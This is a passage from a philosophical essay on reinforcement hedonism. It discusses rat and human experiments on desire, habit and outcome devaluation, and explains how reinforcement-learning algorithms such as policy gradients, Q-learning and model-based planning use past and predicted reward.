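This shows that the theory can be falsified as long as we identify pleasure by something other than its effect on desire, as Berridge does. Falsifying it would be harder if pleasure can be unconscious. In *Pleasure and Desire*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers counts the signals that sugar and fat send from the gut to the brain as unconscious pleasures. If he is right, someone who reports feeling no pleasure might still have some, and a reinforcement hedonist could always suppose that unconscious pleasure was keeping the desire alive.

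Carruthers also thinks that pleasure is a component of every desire. When you consider a trip to the beach, your brain evaluates the imagined trip and responds with some degree of pleasure, which becomes part of how you represent it. Akademika's *Human Motives*, a publisher's summary of his 2024 book, adds that you need not believe the trip will please you. This view is closer to a hedonism of the present than to Garson's theory, although Carruthers concludes that people can be genuinely altruistic. But if every desire contains pleasure, the claim that no desire survives without it becomes true by definition, at least for active desires. Garson's theory requires a desire to be distinct from the pleasure that maintains it.

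### Other things that might maintain a desire

Garson thought the strongest objection concerned the word "only", because something besides pleasure might also maintain desires. It is still easy to accept that someone who enjoys helping the homeless will want to go on doing so, and that someone who is miserable every time may stop wanting to.

Garson admitted that he could not rule this out and called it an empirical question. He added that the evolutionary argument about parents cannot settle it, because two mechanisms for maintaining desires might use different amounts of energy. He defended his theory on the grounds that it preserves what hedonists find convincing and avoids the difficulties of inferential hedonism. That gives hedonists a good reason to switch from inferential hedonism to his theory, but it gives no one else a reason to accept that only pleasure maintains desires. Garson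 also cited Anthony Dickinson's theory that pleasure and pain adjust how much an animal values its goals, but this doesn't show that only pleasure maintains desires either, since other things might adjust those values too.

Since then, experiments on rats have made a second mechanism more believable. In *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain* (2020), researchers used light to activate neurons in the amygdala, a region deep in the brain, whenever a rat encountered a metal rod that gave electric shocks. The rats kept returning to touch and even nibble the rod, despite repeated shocks. According to *Wanting what hurts* (2025), they also climbed over a large obstacle to reach it and sought out signals they had learned to associate with the shocks.

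The stimulation does not seem to have simply felt good, because the researchers also paired it with an almost identical rod that gave no shocks, and that rod did not become attractive. The experiment suggests that an animal can come to pursue something without getting any pleasure from it. The experiment is weaker evidence against Garson, because the stimulation was artificial and his theory is about what maintains people's ultimate desires over long periods. Addiction is a more natural example, if Berridge's explanation of it is correct.

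Allport's functional autonomy conflicts more directly with Garson's theory, because Allport believed that adult motives sustain themselves, while Garson predicted that a desire cut off from pleasure would soon disappear. Most of Allport's examples are consistent with both views. The banker who longs for the sea presumably enjoys imagining it. Even the mother who stands by her criminal son may be sparing herself the pain of abandoning him, and Garson's use of "pleasure" includes the avoidance of pain.

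A better test would be someone who has largely lost the ability to feel pleasure. In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), the philosopher Timothy Schroeder argued that when people are mildly depressed, their pleasure fades more than their desires do. A depressed father, for example, may feel almost nothing when his daughter does well at school, yet want her to do well as much as ever. A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objected that the argument rests on Schroeder's intuition, and that hedonists were mainly trying to explain momentary desires, not lasting preferences. The second objection doesn't help Garson, whose theory is about lasting desires.

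Garson could still say that the father has not been depressed for long enough. To find out, we would have to follow severely depressed people for years and record separately what they enjoy and what they want. Depression also drains energy, so a father who did less for his daughter might not care less about her. But if he still cared as much after five joyless years, and was not merely avoiding guilt or worry, Allport would seem to be right.

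### One cause with two effects

Garson described a discovery that would undermine his theory, namely that pleasure and the strengthening of desires are separate effects of a single cause. People would still tend to keep the desires they enjoyed, but not because they enjoyed them. Troland's theory comes close to this, since he called present feeling "merely an index" of a change in the nerve pathways. His theory might therefore fail Garson's test, even though he called it a hedonism of the past.

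The most likely common cause is dopamine, a chemical that some neurons use to send signals. Garson knew of this view but did not think the evidence was decisive. No published reply to his paper seems to take up the point, but philosophers developing reward-based theories of desire were already debating it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes two rival interpretations of the brain's reward system. Carolyn Morillo argued in 1990 that episodes of pleasure are releases of dopamine by this system. Since these releases, together with beliefs, cause actions, she concluded that desires are episodes of pleasure. Schroeder agreed that the system is involved in both action and pleasure, but he held that it directly produces a kind of unconscious learning and that pleasure is a further effect. In his theory, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive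 this learning.

Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly later gave the example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer. He steps back as his partner approaches, she smiles, and his brain releases a signal that makes him more likely to take the same step next time. The smile, or what it indicates, has acted as a reward, so Juan wants his partner to smile, probably because he wants her approval. He may also feel pleased, but on this theory the pleasure is not what makes her approval something he wants.

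The theory also explains how people acquire new ultimate desires. A baby wants a full stomach and a dry bottom, and its mother's presence often comes just before both. Through learning, the baby can come to want her presence for its own sake, even if it never notices that she is useful. This is much like Gay's explanation of the love of money, except that a learning signal takes the place of pleasure.

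If Schroeder is right, reinforcement hedonism is false. Some of the evidence favors him over Morillo. Certain drugs cause pleasure without acting through the reward system, and rats that have lost the system still seem to enjoy tastes, so pleasure is probably not the same thing as a release of dopamine. But refuting Garson would require evidence of desires growing stronger without pleasure, which these findings don't provide. The Notre Dame review also questioned Schroeder's claim that pleasure comes after the learning signal. It noted that leading researchers, including Berridge, sometimes put pleasure earlier, and that the brain may work in loops, in which case pleasure could be both an effect and a cause of the signal.

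Schroeder's theory has the strange consequence that a creature unable to move or feel could still want sunny days, so long as it could represent them and learn in the right way. It also seems to misdescribe some ordinary desires. In *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, Pober (2024) imagines a man called Homer who loved Milky Way bars as a child. Decades later he buys one, and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet. In Arpaly and Schroeder's version of the theory, a desire is for whatever the reward system treats as a reward when it arrives. Homer got no reward from the candy bar, so the theory implies that he did not want it. Arpaly and Schroeder can say that he wanted a certain taste and was wrong about where to find it, but Pober thinks it more natural to say that he wanted the candy bar and was disappointed.

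Pober therefore identifies a desire with the reward system's expectation that something will be rewarding. This also fits the fact that desires move people before any reward arrives. The expectation is different from a belief, since Homer's mouth might water even if he were sure that a second candy bar would be just as disappointing. Pober's theory resembles a hedonism of the future in that Homer's reward system anticipates a future reward. But this is reward in the technical sense of whatever drives the learning, and Homer need not believe that he will enjoy it.

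## What animals and people expect when they act for a reward

Thorndike's law of effect did not require animals to expect a reward, though his cats may have expected fish when they clawed down the loop. Edward Tolman, an American psychologist who ran rats through mazes, made expectation central to his theory. He held that a rat learns what leads to what, for example that a left turn leads to a corridor and the corridor to food, and acts on this knowledge if it wants the food. As Ormrod (2008) explains in *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques*, Tolman thought that an expected reward influences the response that comes before it, whereas in Thorndike's theory a reward strengthens a response that has already happened. According to Postman, Tolman's group also argued that rewards and punishments could work as signals or "emphasizers" and need not stamp anything in.

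### Learning a maze without food

Tolman and Charles Honzik published the best-known evidence in 1930. They ran three groups of rats through a difficult maze and counted the wrong turns. One group found food at the end every day, another never did, and a third found it only from the eleventh day. Once the rats in the third group had found food, they soon made as few errors as the always-fed rats, and then fewer. If rats learned only from reward, these rats would have improved as gradually as the always-fed rats had at the beginning. Tolman concluded that the third group had learned the layout during the first ten days but had no reason to hurry to the end. He called this latent learning, meaning learning that doesn't show in behavior until the animal has a use for it.

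A defender of reinforcement could answer that the maze may have offered other rewards. The rats may have liked getting out of it, and even the group that never found food improved somewhat. Hull later added incentive, roughly the attraction of the reward, to his formula, where it multiplies habit strength and drive. If the rats had already built up some habit strength, finding food would raise incentive and improve their performance at once. The experiment therefore shows that rats can learn a maze without food, but it is weaker evidence that they expect food.

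Tolman also cited an experiment by Elliott, in which one group of rats ran a maze for bran mash, a favorite food, and another for sunflower seeds. The mash group ran faster. On the tenth day Elliott switched them to seeds, and once they discovered the change, they ran more slowly than the rats that had eaten seeds all along. Both groups now got the same reward, so its effect seems to have depended on what the rats expected. Thorndike might have said that seeds satisfy a rat less once it is used to mash, but he would then have had to explain why, and the easiest explanation is that the rat was expecting mash.

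In 1946 Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish trained rats to take an indirect route to food, then blocked the alley they had used and offered them 18 others. A rat that had only a habit of running down the old alley should have chosen one right next to it, but few did. The most popular choice by far was an alley that headed toward where the food had been. Tolman thought the rats had formed a "cognitive map" of their surroundings. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013), his opponents compared the brain to a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to movements, and he mocked the idea that a rat responds "helplessly" to one stimulus after another.

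It is less clear how much foresight Tolman meant to attribute to rats. According to *Ambivalent Tolman*, a 2026 paper on his influence, he was at first trying to solve problems within behaviorism, and it is anachronistic to give his terms "purpose" and "expectation" the meanings they have for today's cognitive psychologists. But the paper also quotes early passages that can be read that way. In one, Tolman wrote that a simple organism may merely "feel" whether the results it represents would lead to further behavior, while a more advanced one may represent a chain of later results.

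### Expectancy theory at work

Tolman's ideas influenced research on employees too. Steers and colleagues trace Vroom's expectancy theory back to him and to the psychologist Kurt Lewin. Vroom complained that hedonism had "no empirical content", because hedonists had not specified which events are pleasant, how to find this out for a particular person, or how people learn ways of getting pleasure. He explained choices by two quantities that researchers can ask people about. Expectancy is how likely a person thinks it is that an action will lead to an outcome. Valence is how strongly the outcome attracts the person, and it is negative if they would rather avoid it. The motivation to act in a certain way is then

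force = sum of (expectancy × valence)

over all the outcomes the person has in mind.

Suppose an employee is considering longer hours. She thinks they would give her a 60% chance of promotion, which has a valence of 10 for her, and a 90% chance of losing touch with her friends, which has a valence of −4. The force is 6 − 3.6, or 2.4. With her present hours she puts the chances at 20% and 30%, so the force is 2 − 1.2, or 0.8, and she should choose longer hours. Then she hears that the new job means working for someone she can't stand, and the valence of promotion falls to 5. The forces become −0.6 and −0.2, so she should change her mind and keep her present hours, even though she has never tried the longer ones and been disappointed.

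Lyman Porter and Edward Lawler expanded the theory in 1968 to allow for learning. If good work has brought an employee no reward, she will expect less from it in future and may put in less effort. In this version past rewards matter because they change what people expect.

We can't tell from Vroom's formula whether people act for pleasure. The valence of a promotion represents how much the employee wants it, but she may want it for the pleasure of success, for her children's sake or for itself.

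### Spoiling a reward after training

Elliott's rats discovered the seeds by running to them. A stricter test is outcome devaluation, in which experimenters make the animal dislike the reward away from the lever. Adams and Dickinson's *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981) reported the first experiment to do this with illness. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then let some of them eat pellets and injected them with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. Other rats received the pellets and the injections at separate times. After several pairings, the first group ate fewer pellets than the second. When all the rats could again press the lever, which now delivered nothing, the first group also pressed less.

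These rats seem to have combined two things they learned separately, that pressing yields pellets and that pellets are nasty. Neither Thorndike's law nor Hull's formula predicts this. Psychologists call such behavior goal-directed action, because it depends on the outcome the animal expects and how much the animal values that outcome now.

Robert Rescorla's experiments in the early 1990s suggest that illness did more than make the rats less eager for anything connected with food. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes how his rats could press a lever or pull a chain, one for food pellets and the other for sugar water. After he paired one of these rewards with illness, the rats did less of the action that had earned it. A general loss of appetite would have affected both actions. Other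 experimenters have raised the value of a reward by pairing its flavor with sugar, and their rats then did more of whatever had produced that flavor.

### How an action becomes a habit

In 1982 Adams reported that long training could remove this sensitivity. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less after learning to associate the reward with illness, but rats that had made 500 kept pressing. By the usual definition, the action had become a habit, a response that the situation triggers regardless of the outcome's current value.

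Dickinson argued in 1985 that whether behavior becomes a habit depends on what the animal experiences during training, rather than on the amount of training as such. At first a rat sometimes presses a lever quickly and sometimes slowly, and it gets more food when it presses more. After long training it presses at a steady rate, so it no longer sees what happens when it presses less. Its knowledge that food depends on pressing may then stop influencing its behavior. As support, he pointed out that habits also develop after little training if reward depends only weakly on how much the animal does. For example, if food becomes available about once a minute, a rat that presses twice as fast earns hardly any more. He concluded that "the same activity can be either an action or a habit".

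So the same rat may fit different theories at different times. Early on, it presses because it expects food, which the stamped-in link that McDougall attributed to Thorndike doesn't explain well. After hundreds more presses, it may press only because of that link.

### Tasting the sugar water again

In 1991 Bernard Balleine and Dickinson published an experiment that complicates this account. Thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar water in a single session. Some got an injection of lithium chloride immediately afterwards, while others got it after a delay, which left their liking for sugar water intact. The experimenters then let some of the rats drink sugar water again before testing them with a lever that delivered nothing. Rats that had become ill straight after the session pressed less only if they had tasted the sugar water again. Those that had not tasted it pressed as if nothing had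 happened. (Garson describes the nausea as coming hours after the drink, but in these experiments the delayed injection served as the control.)

If the rats had learned that sugar water is followed by illness, they should have pressed less without needing another taste. Balleine and Dickinson proposed instead that the illness changed how the rats' bodies would react to sugar water, and that the rats could not know this until they drank some again. Similarly, someone who got sick after eating oysters may order them again the next week and find them revolting at the first mouthful. Balleine and Dickinson called this discovery "incentive learning". It can also explain the 1981 result, because those rats had eaten pellets again after their first illness and could have noticed the change.

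Hunger seems to work in much the same way. In 1992 Balleine taught well-fed rats to press for an unfamiliar food, then tested them when they were hungry. Hull's formula predicts that they would press more at once, because habit strength was the same and drive was higher. They pressed more only if they had previously eaten that food while hungry. Apparently they had to learn how good the food was when they were hungry before hunger could make them work harder for it.

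Rescorla's results appeared to contradict this, because his rats did the relevant action less after one illness, even though they had not tasted the reward again. The design of the boxes may explain the difference. In Balleine and Dickinson's experiments, the rats pressed a lever and then pushed a panel to reach the drink. Illness reduced panel-pushing immediately, even in rats that had not tasted the sugar water again. Rescorla's boxes had no panel, so pressing the lever was the last thing a rat did before it got the food.

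Balleine and colleagues tested this explanation with 16 thirsty rats that had to perform an opening action and then a final action. Half had to press a lever and then pull a chain, and the rest did the reverse. After 15 sessions with water as the reward, they earned sugar water for one half-hour session. Eight rats got the injection immediately afterwards and eight got it six hours later. When tested the next day without any reward, both groups performed the opening action about equally often, but the rats injected immediately performed the final action less. In a second experiment, all the rats became ill straight after training, and half of them then tasted sugar water again. Tasting it again reduced the opening action but made no further difference to the final one.

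The groups were small, but earlier experiments that changed the rats' hunger gave the same pattern of results, which suggests that expectation influences behavior in two ways. Near a reward, cues for it can attract or repel the animal directly, while further away the animal relies on a value it learned by eating or drinking the reward. A drop in responding therefore does not always show that the animal has used this learned value.

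### Dickinson's theory of what pleasure is for

Dickinson built his theory of pleasure, the hedonic interface theory, on results like these. As Garson explains it, people and some animals have two psychologies. One, which Dickinson called the "beast machine", consists of reflexes, conditioned associations and habits, and responds to bodily needs, such as those caused by thirst or poisoning. The other consists of something like beliefs and desires, including a representation of each goal and of what leads to it. It lets people and animals plan, but also lets them adopt goals that damage their bodies. For example, the two psychologies conflict when a rat presses for a drink that will make it sick.

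Feelings connect the beast machine to the planning system. When the rat drinks, the beast machine reacts to the taste, the rat feels sick, and the feeling lowers the value of sugar water as a goal. Dickinson and Balleine wrote that the function of such experience is to act as "a motivational interface". According to the theory, the rats had to taste the sugar water again because the planning system has no other way to learn that the body now rejects it.

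If this is right, pleasure controls what a rat wants, but the rat doesn't want pleasure itself. The rat presses the lever because it expects sugar water, so its action involves foresight, and it values sugar water because of how drinking it felt in the past. This combination doesn't fit a hedonism of the past about responses or a hedonism of the future. It does fit Garson's reinforcement hedonism, if we extend that view to say that pleasure sets the strength of desires as well as sustaining them.

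The results are good evidence that rats learn the value of a reward by consuming it, but weaker evidence that they learn it through a conscious feeling. The experimenters measured pressing and drinking, not what the rats felt, and an unfelt signal from the gut could lower the value of sugar water just as a feeling could.

### Whether people learn without noticing

Experimenters can ask people what they expect. Thorndike's experiments with marked cards had suggested that approval could change people's choices without their noticing. William Brewer disagreed in his 1974 review of the research, *There Is No Convincing Evidence for Operant or Classical Conditioning in Adult Humans*. He accepted that people's behavior changes in such experiments, but argued that it changes because they work out what follows what and respond accordingly.

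In one common experiment, a tone comes just before a mild shock, and people's palms soon begin to sweat at the tone. When the experimenter tells them there will be no more shocks, much of the sweating stops at once, even though their past experience of the tone and shock together hasn't changed. In other experiments, researchers disguised the connection by giving people a different task to concentrate on, and people who didn't notice the connection generally showed no conditioning.

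This is a serious problem for the view that rewards and punishments act on adults automatically. However, researchers usually question people afterwards to find out what they noticed, and people may forget or pick up the answer from the questions. Some may notice a connection only because they have already started to respond to it. Awareness also doesn't rule out habit, since a person can know that an action is now pointless and still do it.

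### Attempts to give people habits

Until 2018, only one experiment had found that long training makes people's actions insensitive to their outcomes, as Adams had found in rats. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues had 31 people press keys for two snacks. Each person then ate one of the snacks until it lost its appeal. People who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack afterwards, but those who had trained for three days did not.

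*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five failed attempts to produce habits in this way. In two of the experiments, people pressed pedals to avoid a mild shock to one wrist or an unpleasant noise in one ear. The experimenters then disconnected one electrode or removed one earpiece, which made one of the warning signals harmless. The 74 students in the shock experiment had practiced either 2 or 33 times with each signal, and the 72 people in the noise experiment had practiced 4, 48 or 96 times. On average, people cut their responses to the harmless signal by 74% in one experiment and 79% in the other, and kept responding to the signal that still mattered. More practice did not reliably make them less flexible.

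In another experiment, 43 people learned which key to press for various coins. A pretend stock market crash then made some of the coins worth less than nothing. People were about as good at holding back from pressing for those coins after seeing a signal 160 times as after seeing it 32 times.

The remaining two experiments closely followed Tricomi's method, except that they did not use a scanner. They tested 64 people in New York and 51 in Amsterdam. In New York the three-day group pressed 8,642 times on average and the one-day group 1,897 times, while the averages in Amsterdam were 11,407 and 2,105. In both cities people pressed less for the snack they were full of, and extra training did not change this. In Amsterdam, the three-day group was more likely to report pressing "without having to consciously remember to". Practice may have made the action feel more automatic while leaving it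 sensitive to its outcome.

De Wit and colleagues suggested several explanations. Healthy adults may form habits but easily override them when they have nothing else to think about. Most of these experiments gave people two keys or pedals, and rats that choose between two responses during training also stay goal-directed, even when the training is long. Three days may also be too short, since people in a diary study took an average of 66 days to form an everyday habit.

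Pool and colleagues, working at several sites, and Gera and colleagues, using a scanner, later tried to repeat Tricomi's result and also failed. But in both studies most people hardly changed their pressing after eating their fill, however long they had trained. Both teams concluded that the task creates habits so readily that one day of training is enough.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, offered a simpler explanation, that many of these people still wanted the food. They didn't have to eat it on the spot, so they could save it for later. Some may not have eaten until they were full, and others may have pressed because they were bored. The researchers therefore used money instead of snacks and devalued one outcome by making it cost money. They trained 55 people for one day and 52 for three days. The amount of training again made no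 difference, but this time most people's pressing was goal-directed. People were more likely to keep pressing for the devalued outcome if the devaluation had not worked well on them, and some of them had misunderstood the instructions. The researchers found the same connection when they reanalyzed the two earlier studies.

This explanation is more convincing because a habit should grow stronger with practice, and these responses did not. It also shows how easily an experimenter can mistake foresight for habit. If a man is full of M&Ms but presses for more to eat on the train home, he is acting for a reward he foresees, yet his pressing would be classified as a habit under this test.

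People do show habits when they have to respond very quickly. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which people reverted to an old response under time pressure, but the same people responded according to their goals when they had longer to prepare.

It is also uncertain whether human habits need rewards. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) designed one task that varied how often people chose an option separately from how much reward it gave, and another in which people followed instructions and received no reward. They found that people formed stronger habits for the choices they had made more often, and suggested that a habit can arise without any outside reward. Such a habit would not be an example of hedonism of the past, because no earlier pleasure need have strengthened it. It would fit Thorndike's abandoned law of exercise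 better. Nebe and colleagues also found no sign that different laboratory measures of habit measured the same thing, so the results from the two tasks may concern different processes.

### Food or the pleasure of eating it

McDougall had to suppose that animals foresee food but not the pleasure of eating it. The rats that kept pressing for sugar water after their illness do not show that he was right. They did not work out how the drink would now make them feel, but a rat that pressed for pleasure would have kept pressing too, because it remembered sugar water as pleasant and had not yet had a chance to learn otherwise.

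These experiments therefore do not settle whether a rat expects food or pleasure. Garson agreed that a defender of inferential hedonism could explain Dickinson's results naturally, a point he owed to the philosopher Chandra Sripada. He replied that the results support his own theory if we have other reasons to reject inferential hedonism. But his main reason for rejecting it was the evolutionary argument about parents, which does little to explain why a rat wants a drink.

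A rat's last taste of a food seems to determine both how much the rat values the food and how much pleasure it could expect from it. To separate the two, we would have to change the pleasure a rat expects without letting it taste the food again. Researchers could give rats a drug that dulls the pleasure of eating, always in the same box, and let them eat several foods there. Rats lick their lips at pleasant tastes and gape at nasty ones, so the researchers could check that the drug worked. They would then teach the rats, somewhere else, to press a lever for a new food. Finally, they would switch on a light that the rats had learned to recognize as a sign that any food they earned would be waiting in the box where they had been given the drug.

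A rat that presses for pleasure, and can put these facts together, should press less as soon as the light comes on. A rat that wants the food itself should press as before, at least until it has eaten that food in the box and found it dull. If the rats did press less, the researchers would still have to rule out that the rats had come to dislike the box. Pressing as before would tell us less, because the rats might want pleasure but be unable to make the inference.

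Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge came close to separating wanting from expected pleasure in a 2013 experiment that Garson cites. Rats learned to avoid a lever that appeared just before a squirt of extremely salty water in the mouth, which they found disgusting. The researchers then used drugs to give the rats an urgent need for salt for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats went straight to it and nibbled it, before they had tasted the salt water again. Every earlier taste had been disgusting, so they had no experience that would lead them to expect pleasure.

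This is good evidence that an animal can be drawn to something without having learned that it is pleasant. But these rats were approaching a signal, not acting to get salt, and the effect of a signal close to a reward can change at once, as the panel's did for Balleine and Dickinson's rats. A hedonist could also suppose that the need for salt made the thought of it pleasant. That would be a hedonism of the present, and testing it would require measuring what a rat feels before it reaches the salt.

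## How learning algorithms use past and predicted reward

We cannot directly observe whether a rat expects sugar when it presses a lever, but we can at least read the algorithm that trains an artificial agent and find each place where it uses reward. Four common kinds of algorithm use reward differently, and only some of them produce an agent that predicts reward or responds to it directly.

In the examples below, an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers. At first, lever A gives a reward of 1 and lever B gives 0.6.

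### Thorndike's law in a machine

In 1948 Alan Turing described a design for a machine with a "pleasure-pain system". When the machine had no instruction for its situation, it would pick an action at random and record it tentatively. A pain signal would cancel all the tentative entries, and a pleasure signal would make them permanent. Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites this design as an early use of the law of effect in computing.

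They think Thorndike was perhaps the first to state the essence of trial-and-error learning as a principle, and they find two features of his law in their own algorithms. The algorithms search by trying different actions and comparing the results, and they remember by linking each situation to the actions that have worked best in it so far. Natural selection searches but doesn't link actions to situations, and a program that learns from examples labeled with the right answers forms such links without searching.

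Computers also make it easier to answer the old objection that satisfaction cannot strengthen a response that is already over. Sutton and Barto describe algorithms with "eligibility traces", which resemble the trace that Hull proposed, except that a programmer can inspect them directly, while Hull could only infer his. The algorithm gives each recent action a number that shrinks over time. When a reward arrives, the algorithm adjusts each action in proportion to what is left of its number.

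### Strengthening what the agent did

A policy-gradient algorithm changes the policy directly, making rewarded actions more likely. Suppose the policy consists of two numbers, H(A) and H(B), which Sutton and Barto call preferences. They set the odds of each press:

chance of A = e^H(A) / (e^H(A) + e^H(B))

where e is about 2.718. If the preferences are equal, the chance is 0.50. After each press, the algorithm changes both preferences:

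lever pressed: add step size × reward × (1 − its chance)

other lever: subtract step size × reward × its chance

The step size controls how quickly the agent learns. Suppose both preferences start at 0, the step size is 0.1, and the agent presses A and receives a reward of 1. H(A) rises by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5, to 0.05, and H(B) falls to −0.05. The chance of choosing A rises from 0.50 to about 0.525. If the agent presses A again and receives the same reward, the chance rises to about 0.549.

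In this simple version, any positive reward strengthens the action that came before it. If the agent had pressed B first and received 0.6, its chance of pressing B would have risen to 0.515, even though A gives a larger reward. Most versions therefore subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the average of the rewards so far. If that average is 0.8 and the agent is equally likely to press A or B, a reward of 0.6 for pressing B is below the baseline, and the chance of pressing B again falls to 0.495.

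Elliott's rats ran more slowly after sunflower seeds replaced their mash, apparently because they had expected mash. But a learning algorithm can use a running average of past rewards as a baseline, and a reward below this average can weaken a response without any expectation in the policy itself. The algorithm has no record of what the agent was going to get. Elliott's result is therefore weaker evidence of foresight than it seems.

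This kind of agent adapts slowly if lever A stops giving rewards. Without a baseline, a reward of 0 changes nothing, so the agent keeps favoring A until it happens to press B a number of times. With a baseline, an unrewarded press of A makes the agent slightly less likely to press it again. For example, if the chance of pressing A is 0.90 and the average reward is 0.96, one unrewarded press lowers the chance to about 0.898.

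Neither preference is a prediction of reward. Sutton and Barto write that a preference "has no interpretation in terms of reward", and adding 1,000 to both would not change the agent's behavior. The policy also does not need to receive the reward as an input. The training algorithm needs the reward to adjust the preferences, but the agent could press levers just as well if it could not detect the rewards they produced.

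When the policy is a neural network, the algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Ronald Williams's REINFORCE, published in 1992, does this after each episode, such as one game or one run through a maze:

change in weights = step size × return × (direction that makes the action likelier) / (chance of the action)

The return is the total reward from the action to the end of the episode. Dividing by the action's probability keeps the algorithm from favoring an action merely because the agent tries it often. The return includes only rewards that came after the action, but they are all in the past by the time the algorithm uses them.

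Developers train language models in a similar way. According to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), modern policy-gradient methods build on REINFORCE with additions such as a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The model writes a complete response to a prompt, the response receives a reward, and the algorithm uses the reward to make that response more or less likely. The reward need not appear in any text the model reads.

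This is close to what McDougall called a hedonism of the past, except that pleasure plays no part in it. Earlier rewards have shaped the tendency to press A, and the tendency now works without reference to reward. Some researchers instead treat reward as a special part of what the agent observes, as in *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025). The two descriptions are compatible if "the agent" in the second includes the training algorithm as well as the policy.

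### Storing a prediction of reward

Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, works by prediction. For each action in each situation, the agent stores a number, Q, that estimates how much reward will follow. After each action, the algorithm moves the estimate part of the way toward what the agent has just found:

new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × highest Q in the next situation − old Q)

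Here α is the learning rate, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. In the lever example, each press ends the episode, so there is no next situation and the formula becomes new Q = old Q + α × (reward − old Q).

Suppose α is 0.1 and the estimate for A starts at 0. Each rewarded press then raises the estimate by a tenth of its remaining distance from the reward, just as practice raised habit strength in Hull's theory. But habit strength measured the strength of a connection, whereas Q estimates reward. An estimate of 0.1 is too low if A actually yields a reward of 1, but a preference of 0.05 can't be too low or too high in that sense because it doesn't estimate reward.

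After long training, A has a value of 1 and B a value of 0.6. Then A stops giving rewards. The first unrewarded press lowers A's value to 0.9, and the next four lower it to 0.81, 0.73, 0.66 and 0.59. A learner that always chooses the option with the higher value will therefore press A five times without reward before it switches to B.

The delay is longer if reward comes at the end of a sequence. Suppose an agent presses a lever and then enters a food tray, and both actions have a value of 1. If the tray is now empty, the first trial lowers the value of entering it to 0.9. The value of pressing the lever stays at 1, because the agent updated it before finding the tray empty. On the second trial, with γ at 1, the value of pressing the lever falls only to 0.99.

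Sutton and Barto call the difference in brackets in the formula a prediction error. It is zero when a reward is fully expected, so the agent learns nothing from that reward. Many dopamine neurons behave like this. They respond at first to unexpected rewards and later to signals that predict those rewards, and their activity falls below its usual level when an expected reward fails to arrive. In 2013 Steinberg and colleagues activated these neurons in rats when an expected reward did not come, and the rats kept responding when they would ordinarily have responded less. Like pleasure in Troland's theory, the prediction error fades as a response approaches its full strength.

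Q-learning combines hedonism of the past with hedonism of the future, because the agent's estimates come entirely from past rewards but it uses them as predictions of future rewards when it chooses an action. The agent resembles Kant's man who cares only for enjoyment, since it compares how much reward each action brings and ignores where the reward comes from. However, Kant's man could presumably think about what he was going to enjoy, while the Q-learner stores only the value 1 for lever A and no information about the sugar.

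The value that Q-learning assigns to an action may not predict the reward the agent will actually receive. The formula uses the highest value in the next situation, so it estimates what the agent would receive if it always chose the best action. Sutton and Barto describe an agent that crosses a grid beside a cliff, with a reward of −1 for each step and −100 for a fall. The agent takes a random step about one time in ten. Q-learning learned the values for the shortest path, which runs along the edge, and the agent sometimes fell off. Another algorithm, which took the random steps into account, learned a longer and safer path and received more reward during training.

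Stored values can also make an agent look farsighted. Sutton and Barto explain how a program that learns the values of tic-tac-toe positions in a similar way could learn to set traps several moves deep for a shortsighted opponent. Each position on the way to the trap would have acquired a high value in earlier games, so the program would need no model of the opponent and no search through possible continuations. An agent may therefore pass up an immediate gain for a later one without any idea of what the later gain will be.

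### Planning with a model

A model-based agent stores information about its surroundings and uses it to choose what to do. For the two levers, the model might contain four facts: A delivers sugar, B delivers water, sugar is worth 1 and water is worth 0.6. Before each press, the agent looks up what each lever will deliver and how much that is worth, then picks the better one. If someone tells it that A no longer delivers anything, it changes one entry in the model and presses B next time, without first having to press A and get nothing.

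According to Drummond and Niv (2024), Tolman's theory predicts that behavior responds to changes in an outcome's value and in whether the action still produces it. The agent's model stores these separately, so if sugar becomes worthless, the agent can update the value of sugar without changing what it has learned about how to get it.

Planning becomes more useful when the agent has to take several steps. In an example from Sutton and Barto, a rat turns left or right twice to reach one of four boxes. Turning left and then right leads to a reward of 4, and the next best route, two right turns, leads to 3. If an experimenter puts the rat directly into the box that held 4 and it finds only 1, a rat that plans can switch to two right turns on its next run, while a rat that relies on stored values would have to run the maze again, perhaps many times, before changing its choice.

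In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that animals have both kinds of system. They called the stored values a "cache" and compared planning to searching a tree whose branches are possible courses of events. Cached values are quick to use but "divorced from the outcomes themselves", so an animal that relies on them will keep working for food it no longer wants. They therefore attributed habits to cached values and goal-directed action to planning.

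They also suggested that the brain uses whichever of the two systems is less uncertain. Early in training this is usually the planner, because it can apply each new experience to every decision at once, while cached values are updated one step at a time, backward from the reward. After long training, the cached values become fairly reliable. Planning still involves some error at each step of the search, so the brain then uses cached values for actions that are far from the reward.

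The theory explains results that a simple rule such as "practice creates habits" does not. Even after long training, entering the food tray, which comes just before the food, tends to remain goal-directed. The theory also explains why having two actions for two different rewards helps to keep rats goal-directed. They have less experience of each action, so the cached values stay uncertain. Daw and colleagues reproduced this pattern in simulations of both systems, but they already knew the results they were explaining, and they had to assume that each step of planning adds error. The simulations show that the theory could be right, but they are not an independent test of it.

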